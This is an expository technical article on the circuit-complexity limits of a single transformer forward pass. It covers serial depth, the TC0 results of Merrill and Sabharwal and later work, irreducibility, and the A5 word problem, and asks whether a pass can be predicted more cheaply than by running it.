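# Circuit-complexity limits on a single transformer forward pass, and whether the pass can be predicted more cheaply than by running it

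## A forward pass, circuits, and what counts as a cheaper prediction

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. To produce a paragraph, a language model runs one forward pass per token and adds each chosen token to the input before the next pass.

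A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers in order, no matter how hard the question or how long the input. Theorems in circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts functions by the size and depth of the circuits that compute them, show that very shallow circuits can compute what a pass computes. If a pass takes so few sequential steps, can someone predict its output, or learn something useful about its outputs, with much less computation than running it? The answer depends on the network and on what one wants to learn.

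### Inside the pass

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) breaks the pass into stages. The embedding replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers. This vector is the sum of one vector for the token's identity and another for its position, so the same token gets different vectors at positions 3 and 40.

Each layer then does two things. Its attention step moves information between positions. The layer multiplies the current vector at each position by three matrices of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that add up to 1. Position i then receives the weighted average of the values.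 For three positions with scores 2, 0 and 0, the weights are roughly 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Each layer runs several of these attention "heads" in parallel and adds their results to the position's current vector. In a language model, a position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

The feed-forward step treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces every negative number with zero (ReLU), multiplies by a second matrix, and again adds the result to its input vector. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

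Everything up to this point is deterministic. A chatbot's replies vary because of the random draw that follows the pass, so a predictor of the pass only has to get the probabilities right.

### Serial depth and total work

The size of this computation can be measured by its serial depth and its total work. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the result of the one before. Total work is the number of operations, including those that run at the same time. Each layer uses the results of the previous layer, but all positions and heads within a layer can be computed at once, so the serial depth depends mainly on the number of layers.

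Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the steps precisely. An addition or multiplication of two numbers takes one step, and so does a simple function of one number. Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and a ReLU, which makes 2 steps.
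- In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step, since the four run together), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output neuron does the same without the ReLU, which makes 3.

The serial depth is therefore 9. The total work, counting every multiplication, addition and ReLU, is 47 operations. Widening both hidden layers to eight neurons raises the depth to 11 and the work to 159, because adding eight numbers in pairs takes only one more step than adding four, while the number of weights between the hidden layers quadruples.

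The same thing happens at full scale. For a transformer with L layers, T tokens and vectors of length D, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive a depth of order L(log T + log D), where the logarithms come from adding up long lists in pairs. Their upper bound for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, is 11,322 + 20·log₂T, so doubling the input length adds 20 steps to more than 11,000. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) uses an automatic counter to calculate a bound of 21,235 steps for the newer Gemma 4 26B A4B at 256,000 tokens. Both figures are upper bounds because each is the depth of one circuit that performs the computation, and a shallower one may exist.

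The total work in a pass is about two operations per parameter per token, because each weight in a matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* works through a model with 64 layers and vectors of length 4,096. It has about 16 billion parameters, so it needs about 32 billion operations per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, the parameters in the skipped blocks don't count. Comparing positions in the attention step takes additional operations, which outnumber the rest only when the input is longer than about eight times the vector length.

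The LessWrong post *how fast can we perform a forward pass* estimates how long a pass takes when its matrix multiplications run on many processors in parallel. The estimate doesn't depend on the network's width, because a wider matrix can be split among more processors. It depends on the number of consecutive multiplications, which is about two per layer, or 160 for the language model Chinchilla. Given enough hardware, a shallow pass finishes quickly, but the hardware still has to do every multiplication. A prediction saves computation only if it takes less total work than the pass, and low depth alone does not guarantee that.

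### Circuits and their classes

A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes one bit from the bits on its incoming wires, and the last gate gives the output. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and the fan-in of a gate is its number of incoming wires.

The majority function on three bits is 1 when at least two of them are 1. One circuit for it has three AND gates, one for each pair of inputs, and an OR gate that combines their results, so it has size 4 and depth 2. A single threshold gate, which outputs 1 when at least a set number of its inputs are 1, computes the same function with size 1 and depth 1.

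The difference hardly matters with three inputs, but it grows quickly with more, because the AND-and-OR recipe needs one AND gate for every smallest possible majority. Five inputs need 10 of them, 21 inputs need 352,716, and 101 inputs need about 2×10²⁹. No family of circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute majority with constant depth and a size that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit this theorem to a 1984 paper by Furst, Saxe and Sipser.

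A circuit accepts inputs of one length only, so the theory works with circuit families, which contain one circuit for each input length n, and asks how size and depth grow with n. The classes that matter here are these:

| Class | Functions in it |
| --- | --- |
| AC0 | constant depth, polynomial size, AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs |
| TC0 | the same, with threshold gates added |
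| NC1 | depth proportional to log n, polynomial size, gates with two inputs |
| L | an ordinary program whose working memory is proportional to log n |
| P | an ordinary program whose running time is a polynomial in n |

Parity is the question of whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. A circuit of logarithmic depth can answer it by computing the parity of neighbouring pairs of bits, then combining the results in pairs, and so on up a balanced tree, which has ten levels for 1,024 bits. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked version of this construction, with a size of at most 5n² for n input bits.

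The classes form a chain:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

TC0 lies inside NC1 because a logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can count n bits and so replace each threshold gate. NC1 lies inside L because a program can evaluate a logarithmic-depth circuit branch by branch while storing little more than its place in the circuit. L lies inside P because a program with logarithmic memory can pass through only polynomially many states before it stops or repeats one. Majority is in TC0 but not in AC0, so those two classes differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta list no other known separation among these classes, and even whether TC0 equals P was open when their survey appeared in August 2026. A claim that no constant-depth threshold circuit can do some task in P therefore usually rests on the assumption that two of these classes differ.

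Two technical conditions recur in the theorems. The first is uniformity, which requires that one simple program, given n, can generate the family's circuit for inputs of length n. Without this condition, the circuits for different lengths need not be related, and a family can encode answers that no algorithm can compute. For example, the n-th circuit could ignore its input and output 1 if the n-th computer program eventually halts and 0 if it doesn't. Each circuit is trivial, but no computer could produce the whole family, because no algorithm can decide which programs halt.

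Precision is the number of bits in which the network stores each number. If attention spreads evenly over n tokens, each one receives the weight 1/n, and with a fixed number of bits (constant precision) that weight rounds to zero once n is large enough. Theorists therefore often assume log precision, a number of bits proportional to log n, or about 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers with a fixed number of layers compute only functions in AC0 at constant precision and only functions in TC0 at log precision. The next section examines the argument for the TC0 result.

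A theorem about TC0 describes how networks of this design behave as inputs get longer. It does not establish how much computation it takes to predict one particular model, because a trained model with a limit of 256,000 tokens is a finite object that a large enough lookup table could reproduce.

### Irreducibility and the standard of precision

In 2002 the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many processes have no shortcut, meaning that learning the result takes as many steps of computation as the process itself. He called this computational irreducibility. His examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour patterns, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Under rule 250 the row soon settles into a uniform state, so its state after a million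 steps is easy to predict. Rule 110 produces a mixture of regular and random-looking patterns, and Wolfram claims that the only way to find out what it will do is to run it.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram has since extended the idea to neural networks. He argues that training picks out some complicated computation that happens to give the right results, rather than building a structured mechanism, and that people who study the trained network should expect to find only "limited pockets of computational reducibility" in it. He bases this on very small networks and on grids of cellular-automaton rules that he evolved by random mutation.

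In *Setting the Demons Loose*, the philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) objects to the step from "irreducible" to "unpredictable". Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that Wolfram neither says exactly what "as many steps" means nor proves the claim, and that each way of making the claim exact establishes less than it seems to.

One reading rests on the halting problem, the theorem that no single algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. The theorem still allows many algorithms that each give the right answer on a broad range of cases. It also doesn't apply to a forward pass, which always stops after its last layer.

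On a second reading, a process is irreducible when the running time of its own algorithm already has the best possible growth rate. Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the example of a colony of bacteria in which every cell divides once per generation. Finding the population after n generations takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions if the new cells are added one at a time, n steps if the total is doubled each generation, and about log n steps if 2ⁿ is computed by repeated squaring. For 20 generations, that means 1,048,575 additions, 20 doublings or 5 multiplications. But two algorithms with the same growth rate can still differ by a constant factor, in which case the faster one finishes first at every finite size and in that sense predicts the slower.

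Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), cited by Tabatabaei Ghomi, merged neighbouring cells of cellular automata into blocks and found that automata with irreducible rules, including rule 110, can follow much simpler rules at the coarser scale. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only for all cases at once, over infinite time or with infinite precision. No working science meets that standard. Weather forecasters, for instance, grade their forecasts by degree, using measures such as the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If two forecasters are each right on 60 percent of days, the one who always claims 60 percent confidence scores 0.48 and the one who always claims 90 percent scores 0.66. This kind of score suits a transformer because a forward pass outputs probabilities.

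The objection is right that irreducibility does not entail unpredictability, but it does not show that a good rough prediction exists for any given network. Some rough predictions are worthless. One of Tabatabaei Ghomi's own examples of a coarse-grained outcome is rule 0, which turns every cell white, and a description at that level is easy to predict because it contains almost no detail.

### Four kinds of prediction

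A claim that a network is or is not predictable means little unless it specifies the kind of prediction. Here, a predictor is any procedure other than the original pass that produces a claim about the network's output, on one input or over many. Exact prediction is correct on every input, while typical prediction is correct on most. Average prediction gives a statistic over inputs, such as how often some output occurs. Property prediction determines whether some kind of output ever occurs.

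These can differ completely, even for a very simple network. Suppose a network reads n bits, where n is odd, and outputs 1 when more than half of them are 1.

In the worst case, an exact predictor has to read all n bits, because when the first n − 1 split evenly between 0s and 1s, the last one determines the output.

How well typical prediction works depends on which inputs are typical. Suppose a network computes the majority of its input bits. If about 60 percent of the bits in a typical input are 1, a predictor can sample 1,000 bits at random and take the majority of the sample. It will be wrong less than once in a hundred million tries, whether the input has ten thousand bits or ten billion. But if the same network's inputs are fair coin flips, the true majority is usually very narrow, and a sample of 1,000 bits out of a million gives the right answer only about 51 percent of the time.

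The average takes no computation here. Swapping the 0s and 1s in any input changes its output, so exactly half of all inputs give 1. The property question is just as easy, because the all-1s input shows that the output 1 occurs.

Even when a computation has almost no serial depth, establishing one of its properties can take far more computation than running it once. An example is a depth-2 circuit in which OR gates, some with negated inputs, feed a single AND gate. Running this circuit on a given input is trivial, but deciding whether any input makes it output 1 is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. With 100 input bits, trying every input takes about 10³⁰ runs, and no known method is efficient on all such circuits.

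### What it means to be cheaper

A predictor's computation has two parts, a one-time analysis of the network's weights and the work it does for each input after that. Consider a stack of 64 layers, each of which only multiplies a vector of length 4,096 by a matrix, with no ReLU in between. Running the stack on one input takes about 2.1 billion operations. But multiplying by all 64 matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product, which can be computed in advance. Computing it by the schoolbook method takes about 8.7 trillion operations. Each input then takes 34 million operations, a sixty-fourth as many as before, so after 4,096 inputs the operations saved equal those used to compute the product. In a real transformer, the matrices can't be combined this way because the ReLU and the softmax come between them.

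The question becomes trivial without a limit on the one-time part. A table with the right output for every possible input would predict any network exactly, and looking up a row takes almost no computation. For inputs of only 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the table would have more than 10⁴⁵⁰ rows. Such a table also gives any function a shallow circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude it from their definition of depth by requiring the circuit's size to stay polynomial in the number of parameters. A non-uniform circuit family can hide similar one-time work, because its definition does not count the computation needed to find the circuits.

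Some savings have little to do with the structure of a pass. Better software or a faster chip may halve the time or energy every pass takes, which matters to operators, but the factor is still two regardless of the network's size. Here, "materially cheaper" means that the factor saved grows as the network or the input grows. The collapsed stack of matrices qualifies because it saves a factor equal to the number of layers. The sampling predictor for lopsided inputs also qualifies because it reads 1,000 bits however long the input is.

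A single example is enough to show that a forward pass can be predicted with materially less computation than running it takes, but proving that it can't means ruling out every possible procedure, which theorists can rarely do. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that a proof that P and NP differ faces the same obstacle, because it would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible set of weights in a neural network. Most "no shortcut" results are therefore conditional, proving that a shortcut would contradict some assumption that researchers in the field believe.

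Such beliefs can be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables. This also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which makes a stronger claim. He also reports proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture that is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. P versus NP itself was still open at the beginning of December 2026. A theorem of the form "no faster method exists unless the hypothesis fails" remains correct after the hypothesis is refuted, but it is no longer a reason to doubt that a faster method exists.

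For each of the nine cases, we therefore ask what the predictor predicts about the network, how exact the prediction is, and how much computation it takes, both up front and for each input. If the claim is that no method using less computation would suffice, we also ask which assumption it depends on and whether that assumption still holds.

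## A transformer rewritten as a threshold circuit

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and log precision compute only functions in uniform TC0. The proof replaces each operation in the network with a small threshold circuit of constant depth. It uses no hardness assumption, so the refutation of SETH does not affect it.

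### Lookup circuits and adding circuits

The proof needs two kinds of small circuit, one for operations on a few short numbers and one for long sums.

A lookup circuit works like a printed multiplication table. To multiply two 4-bit numbers, it has one AND gate for each of the 256 possible pairs, and that gate outputs 1 only when the eight input bits match its pair. NOT gates invert the bits that have to be 0. Each bit of the answer comes from an OR gate connected to the AND gates for all the pairs whose product has a 1 in that place. On the input 3 and 5, the AND gate for that pair turns on the OR gates for the 1, 2, 4 and 8 places, which gives 15. The depth is 3 whatever the operation, so the same design also works for division and exponentials.

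An operation on k input bits takes 2ᵏ AND gates. With log precision, k is c·log₂n for some constant c, so 2ᵏ is nᶜ, which is polynomial in the input length. This works only because the numbers are so short that a table of all the products of two (log n)-bit numbers has polynomial size. No AC0 circuit family can multiply two n-bit numbers.

A table would be too large for the sums in attention. These sums run over all n positions, and the n numbers together have more than n bits, so the table would need more than 2ⁿ rows. The proof uses threshold gates instead. If the numbers are whole numbers with a few bits each, the circuit can connect a bit worth 1 to a threshold gate once, a bit worth 2 twice, a bit worth 4 four times, and so on. The number of 1s the gate receives then equals the total. A row of such gates tests whether the total is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to the largest possible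 total, which is polynomial in n. For 3 + 5 + 6, the first 14 gates output 1 and the rest output 0. NOT and AND gates detect that gate 14 outputs 1 and gate 15 outputs 0, which means the total is exactly 14, and OR gates then produce the bits of 14. The circuit has four levels of gates (threshold, NOT, AND, OR) no matter how many numbers it adds.

Floating-point numbers have exponents, so they can differ too much in size for this simple version to work. Merrill and Sabharwal shift each one into a long integer, add the integers with a known constant-depth threshold circuit, and truncate the total to p bits. Truncation changes the total by at most a fraction 2^(2−p/2) of its value, or about 0.006 percent for 32-bit numbers.

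### One attention head on three tokens

Take a tiny network in which each token's vector is a single number, and store every number in 8 bits as a whole number of sixteenths, from 0 to 255/16. The three tokens have the numbers 2, 10 and 10. Suppose the query at the third position gives them the scores 2, 0 and 0, as in the earlier softmax example. The circuit for this head has four stages:

1. Three lookup circuits work side by side, one per token. Each takes the third token's number and one token's number, 16 bits in all, and outputs the exponential of the score. Query, key, product and exponential all go into the same table.
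2. An adding circuit computes the total of the three exponentials. In sixteenths, that is 118 + 16 + 16 = 150, so the first 150 of its 765 threshold gates output 1.
3. Three more lookup circuits each take an exponential, the total and a token's number, and output that token's share of the weighted average.
4. A second adding circuit adds the shares.

| Token | Number | Score | Exponential | Share |
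| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 7.375 | 1.5625 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.0625 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.0625 |
| Total | | | 9.375 | 3.6875 |

Without rounding, the head would output about 3.704.

With a thousand tokens, stages 1 and 3 contain far more lookup circuits and the adding circuits are wider, but there are still four stages. The circuits for other heads and positions run in parallel. At each position, one more lookup circuit combines the outputs of the heads with the old vector and carries out the feed-forward step. A layer therefore takes three lookups and two additions in sequence, or 9 + 2a levels of gates, where a is the depth of the adding circuit. Looking up the embedding takes another 3 levels, so a network with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)L. With the four-level adding circuit and 64 layers, the depth is 1,091 whether the input has ten tokens or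 a million.

### One program for all input lengths

Treating a whole vector as one short string of bits simplifies the proof, but at realistic sizes it makes the circuit far too large to build. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so a lookup circuit for it would have 2^65,536 AND gates. In the theorem, the circuit's size is still polynomial in n because the vector length stays fixed as n grows, but the exponent is in the thousands.

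In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) give a more economical construction. They split the network's components into elementary operations, with separate circuits for products, sums, divisions, exponentials and the normalisation steps between layers. They then replace each operation with its circuit, a block of gates, and connect the blocks in the same way as the operations. The resulting circuit's depth is at most the depth of the network's computation graph times the depth of the deepest block, and its size is at most the number of operations times the size of the largest block.

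This version also makes uniformity easy to check. Padding the smaller blocks with unused gates gives every block the same size, a power of two. If that size is 1,024, gate number 5,000 is gate 904 of block 4, because 5,000 = 4 × 1,024 + 904. Every position runs the same column of operations, so one stored copy of the column, together with the weights, is enough to determine what any gate does and where its wires lead. A program can work this out in time proportional to log n.

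Functions with circuits this regular are exactly those that can be defined in a logic with "for all", "there exists" and a majority quantifier, "for at least half of the positions". For example, the sentence "at least half of the tokens are a, at least half are b, and no b comes before an a" is true of exactly the strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. By the theorem, one sentence in this logic describes everything a given transformer computes, at every input length.

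### How attention and precision change the class

The result depends on how a network averages and rounds, so theorists have worked out several variants. Two of them replace softmax. Hard attention puts all the weight on the single highest-scoring position, so it never adds up a long list and needs no threshold gates. Averaging attention splits the weight equally among the positions tied for the highest score, which lets a network count.

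*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that transformers can use more than logarithmic precision and still stay in TC0. Chiang represents the numbers in an averaging-attention network as exact fractions, which each layer lengthens by at most a factor proportional to n. After a fixed number of layers they still have only polynomially many bits, and constant-depth threshold circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of that length. The proof leaves out layer normalisation. For softmax, he allows polynomially many bits and computes the exponential from the first terms of its power series. A softmax network with exact arithmetic also stays in TC0 as long as its yes-or-no answers never depend on a margin smaller than 2^(−p(n)), for some polynomial p.

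At constant precision, the limit depends on when the network rounds. Kolaitis and Sengupta list AC0 as the limit, which fits a network that rounds its running total after every addition. In the 8-bit format above, for instance, a running total of 1s stops growing just below 16, so 20 ones and 20,000 ones produce the same total.

Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, assume instead that the network computes each average exactly and rounds only the result. Truncating an average of 0s and 1s to one binary place shows whether at least half of them are 1s, which no AC0 circuit family can determine. The AC0 limit therefore doesn't hold under this rounding rule, although Kolaitis and Sengupta cite the paper as one of their sources for it.

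Chiang and colleagues bound what a transformer can compute using a logic that can count the positions with some property and compare the counts, but can distinguish positions only by remainders, such as odd and even. A sentence in this logic that uses only odd and even can't distinguish 0011 from 1001, because swapping positions 1 and 3, both odd, turns one string into the other. The logic therefore can't express "every 0 comes before every 1", which an AC0 circuit checks easily. Their result covers networks where each position can draw on all the others. Extending it to language models, where a position draws only on earlier ones, would require a way to compare positions, which this logic lacks.

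| Attention | Precision | Functions computed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | any fraction | in AC0, but not all of it | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Averaging | exact fractions | in TC0 | Chiang |
| Softmax | proportional to log n | in TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax | polynomial in n | in TC0 | Chiang |
| Softmax | constant, rounding during sums | in AC0 | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
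| Softmax | constant, rounding after exact averages | in a counting logic strictly inside TC0, neither containing AC0 nor contained in it | Chiang and colleagues |

Actual number formats have a fixed number of bits, but log precision is often the better model at today's input lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a common 16-bit format can spread attention evenly over about 67 million tokens before the weights round to zero, while an 8-bit format can do so over only about 2,000.

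### Padding with blank tokens

All of these results are upper bounds, so they don't rule out that transformers compute only a small, simple part of TC0, whose simplicity a predictor might exploit. Newer results do rule this out for padded transformers, whose input includes extra blank tokens. Blank tokens add room for parallel work but, unlike written intermediate steps, don't carry results from one pass to the next.

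Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that constant-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens compute exactly the functions in AC0 at constant precision and exactly those in TC0 at log precision. Raising the precision beyond log n doesn't let them compute any more functions. The results hold for both softmax and averaging attention, and for any vector length, provided the number of bits at each position is at least proportional to log n, because with fewer bits the network couldn't tell its positions apart.

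The hard direction relies on giving each gate its own token. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* already contains a construction in which attention evaluates gates. The input to that transformer is a description of a threshold circuit and the bits to run it on. In one layer, each token that stands for a wire fetches the value at the other end of the wire. In the next layer, each gate's token averages the values on its incoming wires and compares the average with its threshold. For example, a gate that needs at least two of its three inputs to be 1 has a threshold of 2/3. If it receives 1, 0 and 1, the average is 2/3, so it outputs 1. Two transformer layers evaluate one level of gates, so a transformer with 2d layers can run any threshold circuit of depth d.

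Svete and colleagues store the wiring in the position vectors instead of the input text. Without padding (blank tokens), attention compares only about n² pairs of positions, which is too few for a circuit with, say, n³ gates. They conjecture that transformers of modest size can't compute all of AC0 or TC0 without padding, unless every function in these classes has circuits of some fixed polynomial size. The AC0 half of the conjecture is already a theorem if the circuits for different input lengths need not follow a common rule.

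Their result allows the weights and position vectors to depend on the input length, as long as one simple program generates them. They credit *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) with a stricter version for averaging attention, in which a single set of weights works at every length.

Because of the equality, a general prediction method can't rely on shallowness alone and has to use something more specific about the network. Any shortcut that worked for every padded log-precision transformer would work for every function in TC0, including difficult ones such as dividing very long numbers and, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, functions whose outputs no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random.

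Even complete knowledge of a small network may not help much with property prediction. The OR-into-AND circuits from the satisfiability problem have depth 3 if the NOT gates count as a level, so one fixed transformer with six layers can run all of them. If the transformer's input starts with the description of such a circuit, deciding whether some continuation makes it output 1 is the satisfiability problem.

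The equality shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. A circuit with n³ gates would also need about a billion blank padding tokens for an input of 1,000 tokens.

### Fixed sizes and trained weights

One objection to applying these theorems is that a deployed model has a maximum input length, so a large enough lookup table could reproduce it and membership in TC0 rules out nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal accept this, writing that their results don't exclude practical transformers that solve difficult problems when the input length n is small.

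Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, give two replies. First, the maximum length keeps growing (their example is GPT-4 Turbo, with 128,000 tokens), so a theory tied to any particular maximum soon goes out of date. Second, some theoretical limits seem to show up at short lengths. The paper cites experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits.

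The parity example is weaker than it seems, because parity is in TC0 and the same survey lists a hand-built softmax transformer that computes it. The failure therefore comes from training or from narrower limits on particular designs, not from the containment in TC0. The objection still holds, and the theorem gives little support for claims about what one deployed model can't do.

The construction is still informative at a fixed size because, for any given network and input length, it gives a circuit whose depth and number of gates we can calculate. For example, the depth of 1,091 for 64 layers does not depend on letting n go to infinity.

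A network can yield a uniform circuit family even if its trained weights follow no pattern. Uniformity concerns how the circuits for different input lengths are related, such as those for 1,000 and 1,001 tokens. If the same network handles both lengths, the program that generates the circuits can store the weights once as a finite list, however irregular the numbers are. For a model with 16 billion parameters, that list contains 16 billion numbers. Its size counts as a constant in the theorem, but the list is most of what a predictor would have to deal with.

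The objection does apply if developers train a separate network for each maximum length and no rule connects the weights. The circuits then form a non-uniform family. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove a version of the theorem for that case, in which the circuits still have constant depth and polynomial size but the functions are in non-uniform TC0.

### The size of the circuit

Translating a network into a threshold circuit does not reduce the computation needed to evaluate it. Each multiplication, addition and exponential in the pass becomes a block of gates. The schoolbook circuit for multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers starts with 256 AND gates, one for each pair of bits, before adding the results. A model with 16 billion parameters does about 16 billion multiplications per token, so this first stage alone takes about 4 trillion gates per token. Lookup circuits need far more gates per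 operation. In the three-token example, each circuit in stage 3 has 24 input bits and therefore uses almost 17 million AND gates to perform one division and one multiplication.

The short program that generates the circuit doesn't reduce this work either. It describes the gates compactly, just as a few lines of code can describe a billion-step calculation, but evaluating the circuit still means computing every gate's output.

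Merrill and Sabharwal also show that, for any transformer covered by their theorem and any input, the network's yes-or-no answer is one particular bit of a divided by b, rounded down. Here a and b are whole numbers that simple logical formulas define from the input. Both numbers may have polynomially many digits, with an exponent that depends on the network, so this one division can take more work than running the forward pass.

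The circuit constructed in the proof also keeps any redundant computation. If two heads in a layer always computed the same result, the circuit would contain both. For the stack of 64 matrices from the previous section, the construction would produce 64 rounds of multiplication, although a single matrix, computed in advance, gives the same outputs. That shortcut depends on the particular operations in the stack, while the general theorem holds whether or not a network has such shortcuts.

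## Multiplying a long list of permutations in one pass

A forward pass computes only functions in TC0, so it must fail on some inputs of any task outside TC0, however well its developers train it. The standard candidate for such a task is to work out where each of five numbered cups in a row ends up after a long list of rearrangements.

A permutation of five objects is a rearrangement of them, and multiplying permutations means carrying them out one after another. A permutation is even if an even number of swaps can produce it. The 60 even permutations of five objects form a group called A5, which means that the product of any two is also even and each has an inverse that undoes it. The word problem of A5 is to find the product of a list of n even permutations.

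### Eight permutations in three rounds

Five digits describe a permutation of five objects. The first digit is the new place of the object in place 1, the second digit is the new place of the object in place 2, and so on. For example, 23451 moves the first four objects one place along and the last object to the front, while 21435 swaps the first object with the second and the third with the fourth. Carrying out 23451 and then 21435 moves the object in place 2 to place 3 and then to place 4. Tracing all five objects this way gives the product, 14352.

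The obvious method keeps a running product, which for eight permutations takes seven multiplications in a row. But the grouping of the multiplications doesn't matter as long as the order of the list stays the same, so a parallel machine can multiply neighbours in pairs:

| Stage | Permutations, in order |
| --- | --- |
| List | 23451, 21435, 23145, 12453, 13254, 51234, 32154, 31245 |
| After round 1 | 14352, 24153, 52143, 21354 |
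| After round 2 | 25134, 41253 |
| After round 3 | 13425 |

Both methods do seven multiplications, but pairing finishes in three rounds. For a list of a thousand permutations, both do 999 multiplications, which take 999 steps one at a time or 10 rounds with pairing. Each multiplication is a lookup in a table with 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries. A small circuit of fixed depth can do this lookup, so the whole tree has logarithmic depth and the word problem is in NC1.

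### Barrington's theorem

David Barrington's theorem from the 1980s makes it unlikely that even a cleverer circuit could manage with a fixed number of rounds. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from this theorem, which states that the word problem of A5 is complete for NC1, meaning that it lies in NC1 and that every function in NC1 can be rewritten as a multiplication of permutations from A5. The rewriting is so simple that each permutation in the list depends on at most one input bit.

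The idea is to build logic gates out of permutations that don't commute, meaning that their order matters. Let σ be 23451 and τ be 31524. To compute the AND of two bits x and y, write a list of four permutations:

1. σ if x is 1, otherwise the identity 12345, which moves nothing
2. τ if y is 1, otherwise the identity
3. the inverse of σ if x is 1, otherwise the identity
4. the inverse of τ if y is 1, otherwise the identity

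If x is 0, only τ and its inverse remain, and they cancel. If y is 0, σ and its inverse cancel. If both bits are 1, the product is the permutation 35214. The product therefore differs from the identity exactly when x AND y is 1.

Like σ and τ, 35214 is a five-cycle, a permutation that moves all five objects around a single loop. Relabeling the objects turns any five-cycle into any other, so the lists for two AND gates can replace σ and τ in the list for a gate above them. A NOT gate does not lengthen the list, because multiplying the last permutation by the inverse of the five-cycle makes the product the identity when the original output was 1 and a five-cycle when it was 0. Each level of gates therefore makes the list at most four times as long. A circuit of depth 10 becomes a list of at most 4¹⁰, or about a million, permutations, and a circuit of depth proportional to log n becomes a list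 whose length is polynomial in n.

Suppose a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision solved the word problem of A5 at every length. By the containment theorem, a TC0 circuit family would solve it too. That family could then compute any function in NC1, because writing the function as a list of permutations takes only wiring. TC0 and NC1 would therefore be equal. So if the two classes differ, every transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision gets some lists wrong.

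Under a slightly stronger assumption, He and colleagues show that the failures are not limited to a few unusual lists. The assumption is that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size fail at every sufficiently large length, not just at infinitely many. On random lists, such circuits are then right at most 1/60 of the time, the rate expected from guessing, plus a margin that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

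Their argument relies on converting a hard list into a random one. Each item gᵢ is replaced by hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ, where h₀ to hₙ are random permutations. The random factors cancel between neighbours, so anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original product from the product of the new list. The new list is uniformly random whatever the original was. A circuit that beat chance on random lists could therefore be used to solve any list, by running it on many randomized copies and combining the answers with another shallow circuit.

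### Whether TC0 equals NC1

Complexity theorists widely believe that the two classes differ, but He and colleagues still marked the question as open in September 2026. SETH was about the running time of satisfiability algorithms, so its refutation does not settle whether the classes differ.

AI systems have since produced many results in complexity theory, but none published by early December 2026 settles whether TC0 equals NC1. The index *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by October 7, including one on depth-three circuits, but no separation of TC0 from NC1. A proof released in November showed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving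 P ≠ NP.

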